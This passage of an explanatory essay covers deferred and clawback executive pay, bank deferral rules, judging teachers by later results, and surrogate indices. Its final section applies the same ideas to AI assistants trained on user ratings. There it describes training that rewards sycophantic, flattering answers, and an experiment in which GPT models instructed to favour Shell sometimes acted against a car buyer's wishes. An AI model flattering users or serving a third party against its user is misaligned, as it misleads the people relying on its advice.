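| Cash, paid at once, with a clawback | The bank asks for the money back | $0 to $100,000 |

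Longer vesting and a holding period give the same result here, but they differ if the executive resigns. She usually loses unvested shares but keeps vested ones, though a holding period stops her from selling them. Some companies extend the holding period beyond her departure, so that she can't escape a later loss by leaving before it appears.

A deferred cash bonus shrinks only if the board cancels some of it, which British banks call applying *malus*. A clawback also needs a decision, and the bank then has to recover money that the manager may have spent. In 2016 the chief executive of Wells Fargo gave up about $41 million in shares after the bank's staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. The shares had not vested, so the bank did not have to collect anything from him.

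Deferred shares rise and fall automatically, but only with the value of the whole company. If the head of lending loses $20 million at a bank worth $40 billion, her $100,000 of shares falls by about $50. For most employees below the top, a long wait for shares is therefore a weak deterrent, and a bonus that the board can cut for a specific loss is a stronger one. Her shares also fall when the bank has losses she had nothing to do with.

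### How long to wait

The case for deferring pay is that evidence of what the agent did emerges over time. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019) work out how long to defer it. In their model, the agent makes one hidden choice, evidence about it arrives over the following years, and she is more impatient than the people who pay her.

Suppose the head of lending can check borrowers carefully, at a cost to her of $30,000 in extra work, or not bother. If she is careful, the chance of a large loss is about 5% a year. If she is careless, it is about 30%. She receives a bonus on a fixed date, provided that no large loss has appeared by then. The useful measure of the evidence is

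I(t) = 1 − (chance that a careless manager is paid at t) / (chance that a careful manager is paid at t).

At zero, the bonus gives her no reason to be careful. At one, a careless manager would never get it. To make care worthwhile, the bonus must be worth $30,000/I(t) to her today. If she discounts the future at 15% a year and the shareholders at 5%, each year of waiting costs the shareholders an extra 10%, so the bonus costs them

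($30,000 / I(t)) × e^(0.10t).

| Years until payment | I(t) | Bonus the bank must promise | Cost to shareholders in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | $141,000 | $128,000 |
| 2 | 0.45 | $99,000 | $81,000 |
| 3 | 0.59 | $92,000 | $68,000 |
| 5 | 0.78 | $105,000 | $64,000 |
| 7 | 0.88 | $139,000 | $69,000 |
| 10 | 0.95 | $233,000 | $86,000 |

After one year, a careless manager is paid almost as often as a careful one, so only a very large bonus makes care worthwhile. Waiting longer lowers the payer's cost until about four and a half years. After that, the evidence improves by less than 10% a year, too little to offset the extra pay the manager requires for waiting. Inderst and Opp derive the general rule that the payer should wait until the growth rate of the information falls to the agent's extra discount rate.

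This also answers part of the objection that pay must rise to compensate for the wait. The promised bonus does rise after year three, and by year ten it is more than twice as large. But the shareholders are still better off paying $105,000 in year five than $99,000 in year two, because they can get the same care from her with less of a reward.

Competition for staff shortens the best waiting period for a bonus. In the example, a bonus paid after about four and a half years is worth $40,000 to the employee today. If she would leave for a rival unless her bonus were worth at least $60,000 today, the bank has to pay more than it would need just to make her careful. The larger bonus gives her more reason to be careful, so a wait of 2.3 years is enough.

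Sometimes evidence about a manager's work comes in bursts, as when nobody can test a bank's lending until a recession. It can then be cheapest to pay the manager on two dates. The early payment helps to keep her from taking another job, and the late one can depend on what the recession reveals about her lending.

Another objection is that luck accumulates. Even the careful manager has a 22% chance of losing her bonus by year five through no fault of her own. Waiting never makes the evidence worse in the formal sense, because the payer can see the whole record and ignore later years that contain only noise, but the manager has to live with the risk. When Inderst and Opp assume that she dislikes risk, the best contract spreads her pay over more dates and levels of performance, and requires better results for the same money as time passes. Private equity funds often have a rule of this kind,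 under which managers share in profits only after the return has passed a hurdle that grows each year.

The model is more useful for identifying what matters than for choosing how many years to defer pay. To choose a number, a board would need to know how fast the records of careful and careless managers diverge, and how impatient its executives are. The model also covers only one decision, while a chief executive makes new ones every year, including how to look good before her shares vest.

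### An account that releases money slowly

*Dynamic CEO Compensation*, by Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, models a chief executive who chooses each year how hard to work, can save money privately, and can raise today's share price at the expense of later value. Their solution is an account that the company sets up when it appoints her. It holds her expected future pay, partly in the company's shares and partly in cash, and she can withdraw only a fraction each year.

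The company keeps adjusting the mix of shares and cash in the manager's pay. In the paper's example, she has to decide whether to give up a week's holiday, which is worth 6% of her pay to her, to work on a project that will raise the company's value by 10%. If her pay is $10 million, including $6 million in shares, the project earns her $600,000, the same as the holiday is worth to her, so she works.

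If the share price then halves, her shares are worth $3 million and her total pay is $7 million. The holiday is now worth $420,000 to her, but the project would earn her only $300,000. The account therefore uses $1.2 million of its cash to buy shares, which raises her holding to $4.2 million and restores the incentive. Because the shares are bought with her own cash, she is not rewarded for failure, unlike an executive whose board resets the price of her options after a bad year.

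Rebalancing the account maintains the manager's incentive to work, while releasing the money slowly deters short-termism. If the share price jumps, rebalancing converts some of her shares to cash to reduce her risk, but the cash stays in the account. A gain that comes from cancelling research can therefore reverse before she can spend it. The gradual release continues after she retires, because otherwise she could inflate the share price in her last year and leave with the gains.

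Releasing pay slowly is not quite enough to deter an impatient manager from sacrificing future value. Suppose she can add $1 to this year's value at a cost of $1.05 next year, and she discounts next year by 10%. If she owns the same stake in both years, she values the future loss at only about 95 cents, less than the $1 gain, so she goes ahead. To deter her, next year's pay must be about 5% more sensitive to the share price than this year's. In the full model, sensitivity therefore rises throughout her career. This exposes her to more risk, so the company must pay her more to compensate.

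Edmans and colleagues prefer a deferred-pay account to clawbacks because it stops the company from paying too early, whereas a clawback tries to recover the money afterwards. The board also has nothing to decide once the account is running, which helps if directors are reluctant to confront a chief executive they appointed. But without the board's judgment, the account treats bad luck and bad decisions alike.

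### The last years in office

In theory, an account of this kind can entirely remove the temptation to manipulate. Marinovic and Varas (2019) conclude in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* that a company should nonetheless tolerate some manipulation.

Deferring an executive's pay past retirement can cost a company more than the manipulation it prevents. A retired executive no longer works for the company, so tying her wealth to its share price discourages earlier manipulation but does nothing for her effort. She also has to be compensated for the risk. Suppose that making her keep a large block of shares for five years after she leaves would prevent $500,000 of damage in her final year, but she would want another $800,000 to agree to it. The company would do better to put up with the damage.

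In the best contract, the company defers pay mainly while the executive is still in office, and less after she leaves. Her long-term incentives are largest at the start and shrink towards the end of her tenure, when her pay becomes very sensitive to short-term performance. She therefore manipulates performance most in her final years. The research cuts that Dechow and Sloan found among departing chief executives could occur even under a well-designed contract, so they do not prove that a board has been careless.

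The two theories disagree about whether strong performance should bring vesting forward. In Marinovic and Varas's contract it does, and weak performance delays vesting, which lets the company adjust long-term incentives without weakening the executive's incentive to work. Edmans and colleagues warn that early vesting after a rise in the share price may encourage her to inflate the price and cash out. Their contract can adjust incentives without this problem because it keeps her shares in an account, where they can be sold without releasing the money to her. Which contract is better depends on how costly it is to keep an executive exposed to the share price after she leaves, and neither paper measures that.

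*Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) presents a model in which longer vesting can encourage short-termism because the board may replace the chief executive before her options vest. Suppose she would forfeit $5 million of unvested options if the board dismissed her next year. If a good quarter cut the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, it would be worth $500,000 to her. If the same options had already vested and she only had to hold them for five years, she would not lose them by being dismissed. The drawback of holding periods is that she also keeps the options if she deserves to be dismissed.

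The jump in departures after companies removed vesting periods suggests that unvested pay also discourages managers from resigning. But a rival that badly wants a manager can pay her for what she forfeits by leaving. If it pays in cash, she no longer has to wait for the money, and her old company's shareholders can no longer make her share in a loss that appears later.

### Compulsory waiting at banks

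Governments have regulated deferred pay most heavily in banking. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial rules, adopted principles on bankers' pay, and many countries followed with laws. British rules from that period made banks defer the variable pay of their important risk-takers for three to seven years and keep it open to clawback for seven to ten (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*). The rules applied well below top management, covering 1,641 people at Barclays in 2017.

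The rules address a different problem from that of the cancelled research project. If a bank expects the government to rescue it, its lenders charge too little for risk, and its shareholders gain when it gambles. The head of lending who takes too much risk is then doing what shareholders want while taxpayers bear the loss, so the problem is not short-termism in the strict sense.

Making bankers wait longer for their bonuses does not necessarily make them more careful. Shareholders write the contracts and still want the risk, and they can respond to a compulsory delay by changing the size of the bonus or moving pay into salary. Hoffmann and colleagues say the rule works like a tax on shareholders, and makes bankers more careful only if it taxes contracts that encourage carelessness more heavily than contracts that encourage care.

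Suppose a bank can get modest care with a contract that costs $50,000 and pays out in year two, or great care with one that costs $100,000 and pays out in year four. A mandatory three-year wait makes only modest care more expensive, so the bank moves towards great care. An eight-year wait makes both more expensive. If each extra year adds 10% to the cost, modest care costs about $39,000 more and great care about $46,000 more, so the bank moves towards modest care. These figures leave out any saving from better evidence. The paper concludes that strict deferral always backfires because careful bankers need bigger bonuses, which cost more to delay.

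A moderate deferral rule reliably helps only when bankers have good offers elsewhere. Those offers fix the value of their pay, so the bank can get more care only by waiting for more evidence before paying, and contracts that induce more care already pay out later. When bankers lack such offers, the bank may get more care by paying a larger bonus on the same date, and even a moderate rule can make care more expensive.

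Adding a clawback on bonuses achieves nothing more in this model. A bank that must wait until year four to pay a bonus will already make it depend on what has happened by then. If competition for staff is strong, the bank will also turn some of the bonus into salary, which the rule does not cover. Hoffmann and colleagues cite research by Colonnello and others that found banks did adjust salaries or bonuses in response to such rules. To close this gap, regulators would have to extend clawbacks to salaries.

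The three economists would rather make bank shareholders put up more of their own money, because shareholders with more to lose will write more careful pay contracts. They would add moderate deferral for staff who could earn a lot elsewhere. Their argument is theoretical and rests on the assumption that shareholders are the source of the problem. Where weak boards let bankers write their own contracts, requiring longer deferral could help shareholders as well as taxpayers.

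Britain shortened its deferral periods in 2025. In this theory, the change might make bankers more careful if the old periods were so long that banks had replaced bonuses with salary. If the old periods were moderate, the change removes some of the pressure on banks to reward care. The salaries that British banks pay over the next few years should help to show which case is closer to the truth.

### What a clawback can reach

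Clawbacks let a company pay an executive promptly and still make that pay depend on later results, which makes them look like the strongest remedy. However, they apply only after certain events, and the money is hard to recover.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let the SEC recover some pay from chief executives and finance chiefs after misconduct led a company to restate its accounts. The law professor Jesse Fried counted 14 enforcement actions under the Act's clawback provision between 2002 and 2012. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 included a broader clawback, which the SEC implemented in 2022 through Rule 10D-1. Stock exchanges must now require listed companies to recover excess incentive pay that executives received in the three financial years before a restatement, whether or not anyone was at fault.

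Suppose a chief executive received a $1 million bonus because the company reported a profit of $104 million, and the company later corrects the profit to $98 million. If the bonus formula would have paid $400,000 on the corrected figure, the company must recover the other $600,000, even if she acted honestly and the board thinks well of her.

Now suppose the profit was $104 million because she cancelled the research project. The accounts are accurate, so there is no restatement and no pay to recover, even if everybody later agrees that the project was worth $15 million. Rule 10D-1 applies to misstated accounts, so it doesn't cover most of the short-termism in this literature, in which managers make bad decisions but report the results accurately.

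Compulsory clawbacks could make executives more likely to postpone research to raise profits. An executive who needs another $4 million of profit can assume that more customers will pay their bills, or she can postpone research. A clawback makes the first choice riskier but not the second. The finance executives whom Graham and colleagues surveyed already preferred the second choice before clawbacks became compulsory. Fewer restatements after a clawback would therefore be a good sign for accounting, but would not show that companies were investing better. Judging that would also require looking at research, advertising and maintenance.

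A company can write a broader clawback that covers large losses or failed projects as well as restatements, but luck then becomes a problem again. If the rule covers any project that fails, a sensible executive will avoid risky research, which is the behaviour the clawback was meant to discourage. Clawbacks work best when the early figure is easy to manipulate and the later one is reliable. When later results are mostly noise, or the executive is very impatient, paying her promptly on the early figure may cost shareholders less.

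As first proposed, the SEC's 2026 overhaul of pay disclosure would keep Rule 10D-1 and companies' duty to recover pay under it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review before the proposal had expected that the SEC might pare the clawback rules down. Goodwin's *SEC Releases Highly Anticipated Proposal To Reform Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes changes that would simplify what companies disclose about clawbacks.

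### When shareholders vote for longer pay

The best direct evidence on lengthening executives' horizons comes from close votes on shareholder proposals. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, collected 808 proposals that shareholders of American companies voted on between 1997 and 2012. Each proposal asked the company to use more long-term pay, such as shares or options that executives could not cash in soon, or plans that paid out only if executives met multi-year goals.

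More than half of the proposals received under 30% of the vote. Companies that pass such a proposal probably differ from those that reject it, so Flammer and Bansal concentrated on close votes. At Lucent Technologies in 2005, for example, a proposal won 50.1% of the vote. Chance largely decides whether a proposal that close passes, as with the students who scored 59 and 60, because nobody can steer thousands of shareholders to 50.1%. The votes do not bunch at the 50% line, and the companies just above and just below it looked alike before the vote.

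On the day of the vote, share prices rose by 1.14% more where the proposal narrowly passed than where it narrowly failed, based on curves fitted to all 808 votes. The simplest comparison, which uses only the 65 proposals within five percentage points of the threshold for passing, gives 1.42%, with a margin of error from about 0.1% to 2.7%. Investors clearly liked the result, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

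Later results also fit the idea that executives had been neglecting the long run. Two to four years after the vote, the annual return on assets was 0.9 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 11.3%. In the year of the vote, all three measures of performance had been slightly lower, though not by enough to rule out chance. Research spending, which averaged 3.9% of assets, rose by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. The companies later obtained more patents, other inventors cited them more often, and a larger share explored fields new to the company. Few chief executives left, so those who stayed seem to have changed their behaviour.

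This evidence is stronger in one respect than the evidence from vesting dates, which doesn't show whether the lost projects were any good. Here research increased and profit rose afterward, though Flammer and Bansal point out that they can't tell whether the research caused the higher profit.

The 1.14% gain is large for a non-binding vote, about $160 million for the median company, which was worth $14.2 billion. Long-term pay did rise afterwards, so many boards seem to have acted on the vote. But investors may also have seen the vote as a sign of something else, for instance that shareholders had become strong enough to defy managers, and a board that feels watched may improve in ways unrelated to vesting. The companies in the study also resemble large firms with activist shareholders, so the result may not hold for others.

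Changing pay only at the top may not be enough. *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics* (Blanco-Fernández, 2026) simulates a company in which a chief executive chooses among plans proposed by three departments whose staff are rewarded for short-term departmental results. The company did best when the chief executive had the same short horizon as the staff. The longest horizon produced the worst performance and the widest pay gap. A simulation with 12 decisions and 30 employees provides little evidence of how often this happens in real companies, but it identifies a condition that research on chief executives mostly ignores. If department heads propose only projects that pay off this year, a patient chief executive has nothing better to choose from. The British bank rules, for all their problems, did apply to the people who make the loans.

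Companies have not moved far towards longer-term pay. According to FCLTGlobal's *The Risk of Rewards*, the average duration of chief executives' pay plans across a worldwide index of listed companies is 1.7 years, little more than the 1.44 years that Gopalan and colleagues measured in the United States before 2010. The two figures cover different countries and may not use the same method. FCLTGlobal, which campaigns for longer horizons, concedes that claims about the long-term effects of performance pay rest more on theory than on evidence. A 2023 survey cited by Blanco-Fernández found that shareholders thought longer horizons could improve performance, while directors thought current ones were long enough.

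Shareholders may soon have fewer chances to submit non-binding proposals of the kind that Flammer and Bansal studied. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which governs these proposals, and leave the matter to the states. In November, Goodwin reports, a committee of lawyers in Delaware, where most American listed companies are incorporated, published a possible replacement. Under the committee's plan, shareholders could submit such proposals only at companies worth at least $30 billion. More than half of the companies in the study were worth less than that at the time of the vote.

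## Judging work by its later results

Deferring a bonus does little good if the bonus still depends on this year's profit. A board can also tie the reward to what the work eventually led to. To measure the effect of that change, researchers need the early signal and the later result for the same agents. Companies rarely supply both, because nobody learns what a cancelled project would have earned. Researchers can get both from teaching, since students who finish one course usually go on to another.

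### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students who attended the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Even students who chose a humanities degree had to follow introductory calculus with courses that build on it, including Calculus II and six engineering courses, so a bad instructor could not drive them out of the subject.

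The academy's registrar assigns students to instructors at random. At most universities students choose their instructors, so good results may only mean that able students signed up. Schools have the same problem. Carrell and West cite research by Jesse Rothstein in which fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect their pupils' fourth-grade scores. Teachers can't change scores from the year before, so the pattern must come from how schools allocate pupils. At the academy, instructors of follow-on courses had no measurable effect on the calculus grades their students had already received.

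Instructors could not raise grades by marking generously either. They all used the same syllabus and exam, and they divided the marking by question, with one instructor marking the first question for every student and another marking the second. But they saw the exam in advance, so they could choose how closely to teach to it.

An instructor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus grades by about 5% of a standard deviation, or roughly half a mark out of 100. The effects on grades in follow-on courses were about as large, but instructors who did well on one measure tended not to do well on the other. The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations of instructors' effects.

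| | Effect on calculus grades | Effect on follow-on grades |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor has taught for more than three years | −0.79 | +0.66 |
| Students rate "amount you learned" one point higher | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Students rate the instructor's effectiveness one point higher | +0.54 | −0.45 |

When Carrell and West ranked the instructors by their effects on calculus grades and on grades in follow-on courses, the correlation between the two was −0.68. Student ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with the effect on calculus grades and −0.31 with the effect on follow-on grades. The instructor who ranked last for follow-on grades ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for calculus grades.

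These rankings are less precise than they look. The average instructor taught about seven classes of 20. Given the amount of luck that Carrell and West estimate, only about a quarter of the differences between instructors' average results would reflect the instructors themselves. Their direct estimate of the link between the two effects implies a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error wide enough to include any correlation. Calculus grades and student ratings therefore seem to have been an unreliable guide to who prepared students well, but it is less certain that they favored instructors who prepared students worse.

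The study also doesn't show that instructors were chasing grades or ratings. Newer instructors may simply keep to the material on the exam while experienced ones range more widely. Students with a disappointing calculus grade may also work harder afterwards. If so, a college that paid instructors for their students' grades in later courses would reward some of them for those disappointing calculus grades.

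### Teachers whose pupils earn more

Other research on teachers finds that an early measure can predict pupils' results in adulthood. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) linked the school records of about a million children in a large American district to their later tax records. They calculated each teacher's *value-added*, which is how far her pupils' test scores were above or below what their earlier scores and backgrounds predicted. Pupils who spent one year with a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation higher were 0.82 percentage points more likely to be at college at age 20, when the average was 37%. At 28 they earned 1.3% more.

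These pupils did not get their teachers at random, so the researchers also looked at what happened when teachers moved. If a strong fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next year's fourth-graders have weaker teaching on average, while little else about the school has changed. With this method, the estimated effect on college attendance was 0.86 percentage points, almost the same as in the first comparison. The method was too imprecise to measure the effect on earnings, so that estimate rests on the first comparison.

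The effect on test scores faded quickly in the following grades, but the benefit reappeared in adulthood. Judging these teachers by their pupils' scores two or three years later would have missed most of what they achieved, so a later measure is not always better. The same caution applies to the academy, where a grade in an engineering course is still only an early sign of how well an officer will do.

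### Why both findings can be true

A test score rises with understanding and with coaching, which takes time from other teaching, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's school example. Suppose that coaching worth one mark costs pupils d marks' worth of lasting understanding. If able teachers are no more or less inclined to coach than others, the covariance between a teacher's effect on scores and her effect on understanding is

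Var(ability) − d(1 − d) × Var(coaching).

With d at 0.5, this is positive unless the standard deviation of coaching is more than twice that of ability. High scores identify the better teachers when teachers differ mainly in ability, but they identify those who coach most when teachers are about equally able and differ greatly in how much they coach. The academy may be closer to the second case, since its instructors share a syllabus and have all seen the exam, but nobody measured their coaching.

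The formula also suggests that a good measure can get worse once it affects people's pay or jobs, because some teachers will respond by coaching much more than others. Chetty and colleagues estimate that replacing the worst 5% of teachers with average ones would raise pupils' lifetime income by about $250,000 per classroom in present value, or $185,000 if schools had only three years of scores to judge by. Both estimates, they note, assume that value-added stays about as informative when schools use it to evaluate teachers. Districts such as Washington and Los Angeles had only begun to do so when the paper appeared, so most of the teachers in the data probably had less reason to chase scores than later teachers would.

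Grades are easier to inflate than test scores because teachers award them themselves. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) used records from high schools in Los Angeles and Maryland. Students whose teachers inflated average grades later had lower test scores, were less likely to finish school or go to college, and earned less. For each year she taught, a teacher whose grade inflation was one standard deviation higher reduced her students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872. Teachers who were lenient only about the pass mark raised graduation rates but had little long-run effect. Denning and colleagues find that grade inflation is distinct from value-added, which is why research can link higher test scores to later success but inflated grades to worse outcomes.

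### Forecasting the late result

A school can't wait until its pupils are 28 to decide whether to keep a teacher or a programme. It can use a *surrogate measure*, an early measure that predicts a later outcome. Trials of blood-cancer drugs, for example, can be shortened by using blood-cell counts. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several such measures into one forecast.

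The method needs two sets of data. One follows past students, say, from their early results to their late ones, and shows how much weight each early measure deserves. The other is an experiment that records early results only. In the simplest version, with weights γ₁ and γ₂ from the past data,

forecast effect = γ₁ × (effect on measure 1) + γ₂ × (effect on measure 2).

The forecast is right if the experiment assigned people at random and two other conditions hold. First, the programme must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, so that once we know someone's early results, knowing whether she was in the programme would not change our prediction. Second, the early measures must predict the late outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the past data.

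*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden traits can break the first of these conditions even when the whole effect passes through the early measures. For instance, motivated students do better both early and late, so a forecast based on past data gives early results too much weight and comes out too high.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job programme for people on welfare. In Riverside county, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and forecast them from the early ones, using weights from three other counties.

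| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far, points | Surrogate index, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, so employment rose quickly and the gain then shrank. Anyone who assumed that the early gain would last would have estimated nearly twice the true effect. The index came close to the true effect after 18 months.

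Nobody in 1990 could have known that six quarters of data would be enough and three would not. The conditions can't be tested without the late results. The researchers' check also suggests that the counties were not fully comparable. Without the assumption that the early measures capture the whole effect, the six-quarter data are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have already matched long-run results in several studies.

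### When the agent aims at the index

Suppose a college wants to know whether a new way of teaching calculus helps students in engineering two years later. Its records show that

engineering mark = 20 + 0.2 × (exam mark) + 0.5 × (mark on unfamiliar problems).

In a trial with randomly chosen classes, the new method raises exam marks by 2 and marks on unfamiliar problems by 4. The forecast gain in engineering is 2.4 marks, with 0.4 from the exam gain and 2.0 from the gain on unfamiliar problems. If the method helps only by improving what those two tests measure, the college can use this forecast to judge it two years early.

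Suppose the college starts paying instructors according to the index. One of them works out which kinds of "unfamiliar" problem tend to come up and drills his students on them. Exam marks rise by 4 and the other marks by 6, so the index rises by 3.8. But his students recognise the problems without understanding them, and the drilling has replaced explanations they needed, so their engineering marks fall by 1.

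The weights came from students whose marks were high because they understood calculus. A student who reaches 80 through drilling is worse prepared than earlier students who reached 80, and the two tests don't show the difference. Taking 3.8 off everyone's index would not stop the drilling, because drilling would still raise a student's index, which makes this another case of signal jamming.

Using more measures helps if the agent can't easily raise them all at once. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on an advertisement predict sales until somebody writes a misleading headline, and also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. A test with entirely new questions each time is also harder to coach for. Carrell and West mention a proposal by Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to combine such tests with pay based on how a teacher's students rank against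 similar students.

Online companies face this problem whenever they use a one-week experiment to decide on a permanent change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant described how engagement after 7 days might predict engagement after 60 days in past experiments, but stop doing so once a team starts sending users a notification every seven days. When Facebook switched off some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years.

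The experts nevertheless agreed that long-run effects seldom have the opposite sign to short-run ones, though they admitted that there is little systematic public evidence for this. Companies usually end an experiment early if it goes badly, so the experiments that run long enough to show long-run effects are unrepresentative.

Even a good index of early results can lead to quite a few wrong decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which covers 200 experiments at Netflix, found that an index agreed with the two-month result about 95% of the time. But roughly four in five of the two-month results showed no clear effect, so the index could agree often just by showing no clear effect either. The two-month results supported 79% of the launches the index would have recommended, and the index would have recommended only 65% of the launches those results supported.

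### When to wait, forecast or ask someone who knows

Waiting for the real result makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, as when a college dismisses an instructor. It has a cost besides delay, because other people affect the result in the meantime. At the academy, the spread in follow-on grades due to the follow-on instructors was nearly three times the spread due to the introductory ones. (With AI assistants, researchers have tried simulating the consequences of an answer so that nobody has to wait for them.)

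A forecast is more useful when the decision is easy to reverse. In the example, the college could adopt the new teaching method now and drop it in two years if engineering marks fall. If the method will either raise marks by 2.4 or lower them by 1, adopting it now is the better bet unless the chance of a loss is above about 70%. The college should keep some randomly chosen classes on the old method so that it has something to compare the engineering marks with. Sigerson and colleagues say that even a few long experiments are valuable for checking an index, though an index that works for notifications may mislead about search rankings.

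An index is a poor way to judge the chief executive who cancelled the research project. There are few similar past projects to learn the weights from, and she would know which figures her board was watching. The board would do better to ask someone who can interpret the laboratory results and question her reasons. If it can't find such a person, the argument for weak incentives applies.

There is some evidence that informed judgement works. Carrell and West cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren in which head teachers' evaluations of their staff were the best predictor of pupils' achievement. The experts at the platform workshop also supported adjusting a forecast when they knew how a new experiment differed from past ones.

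The academy's students attended every class, but they rated their instructors before they had tried to use the calculus. Instructors in the follow-on courses see which students can use it, so they are probably better judges of the teaching. Because colleagues also have favourites, the college could check their opinions against follow-on grades every few years.

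## How AI assistants are judged on near-term signals

Users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude are in much the same position as the academy's students, because they usually rate an answer before acting on it. Developers then use the ratings in training, so one person's rating can affect the answers other people get later.

### From ratings to answers

An assistant starts as a language model, a program trained on a very large collection of writing to predict text. The developer then trains it to imitate good example answers, and after that on *preference feedback*, meaning ratings or comparisons of its answers. When raters choose between candidate answers, the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

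Raters can't read every answer that the assistant produces during training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, s. In the usual version,

chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)).

Suppose a man skipped his sister's wedding for a business trip and asks an assistant whether he did anything wrong. The assistant could answer that his priorities were reasonable (answer 1) or that his sister is probably hurt and he should apologise (answer 2). If 60% of raters prefer answer 1, its score will be about 0.4 higher than answer 2's.

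The developer then adjusts the assistant so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Many developers also penalise it for drifting far from the starting model, and β sets the size of that penalty. If training ran all the way to its best possible score,

odds of answer 1 over answer 2 = odds before training × e^((s₁ − s₂)/β).

If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1 (an invented value), it would end up giving answer 1 about 98% of the time. Real training stops short of that, but a modest majority among raters can still lead the assistant to strongly favor the answer they prefer.

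Ratings are one of several influences on how AI assistants are trained. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now often train on synthetic examples generated from written principles, though human feedback still plays a central part. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several training criteria, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like the answers.

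### The assistant as an agent

In economists' terms, the man who skipped the wedding is a principal who has delegated part of his judgement to an agent, the assistant. Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply these terms to AI in *Aligned with Whom?*. They point out that delegation works only if the agent has some discretion, because the principal wants to use knowledge or time that he lacks. That discretion also allows the agent to cause harm when its aims differ from his.

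A user's rating of an AI assistant is also a near-term signal. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, compared with three months for a chief executive's profit figure. Training on that rating gives the assistant an incentive horizon as long as the conversation.

The results that matter to him come later. His sister may forgive him or stop calling, and the developer will probably never find out. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. Later outcomes are sparse and hard to trace to one answer, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful. The man himself can't know what would have happened if he had apologised, just as nobody learns what a cancelled research project would have earned.

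Training raises the score by whatever means work, whether the advice gets better or merely more flattering. Suppose raters suspect flattery and take half a point off every answer. The formula for the rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the deduction cancels out and flattery works as well as before. As with investors in Stein's signal-jamming result, a general allowance doesn't help. Raters would have to recognise which answer flatters and mark that one down.

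### No salary to lose

Reward works differently for AI assistants than for managers. A chief executive wants money and a good career before the board writes her contract, and the contract gives her a reason to serve shareholders. Korinek and Balwit describe this as the standard problem in economics, where the agent's goals are given and the principal looks for the right incentives. With AI, the developer has to give the agent its goals.

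A thumbs-up helps shape the dispositions of a later version of the assistant rather than rewarding the current one. That later version will behave in much the same way whether or not anyone rates it. A manager may change her behaviour on the day her bonus formula changes, but an assistant keeps its habits until its developer retrains or re-instructs it.

An assistant can be short-termist without intending to be. The manager in Stein's model knows that she is borrowing from next year's earnings, but training can produce flattery simply because flattering answers scored well, with no plan to deceive anyone. Such an assistant would not meet Allaire's definition of short-termism, which requires a conscious decision, but it would meet the one used here. The test for a sincere chief executive was whether she would have made the same choice if her reward had depended only on later results. The test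 for an assistant is likewise whether the same model would have given the same answer if it had been trained on how things turned out. Researchers can check this by training two copies of a model, as one experiment with simulated consequences has done, but they cannot make the same comparison for a chief executive.

Korinek and Balwit see a "deeper equivalence" between the two problems. They argue that economists rely on incentives because a principal has little power to reprogram a person, though parents and military leaders do try to instil goals. The equivalence is useful for thinking about firms, where a new manager may absorb the habit of "making the quarter" from colleagues. But a developer has far more control over an assistant's dispositions than a board has over an executive's, so the developer bears more of the blame for bad ones.

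Phelps and Ranson (2023) argue in *Of Models and Tin Men* that ordinary incentives may still matter, because users can't retrain an assistant that somebody else has trained. Forty contractors supplied the feedback that shaped OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and millions of people with other values then used it. Phelps and Ranson propose handling such conflicts as firms do, by reducing what the agent can hide and offering it external rewards.

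In one version of their experiment, the researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to shop for a customer while being deeply committed to the oil company Shell. The customer had $50,000 and preferred an electric car, and the shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000. Both models sometimes went against the customer's wishes, and GPT-3.5's choices depended more on who would read its explanation. Because the researchers wrote the conflict into the instructions, the result shows that these models, now long out of date, could serve somebody other than the customer, but it gives little evidence about whether a model responds to rewards.

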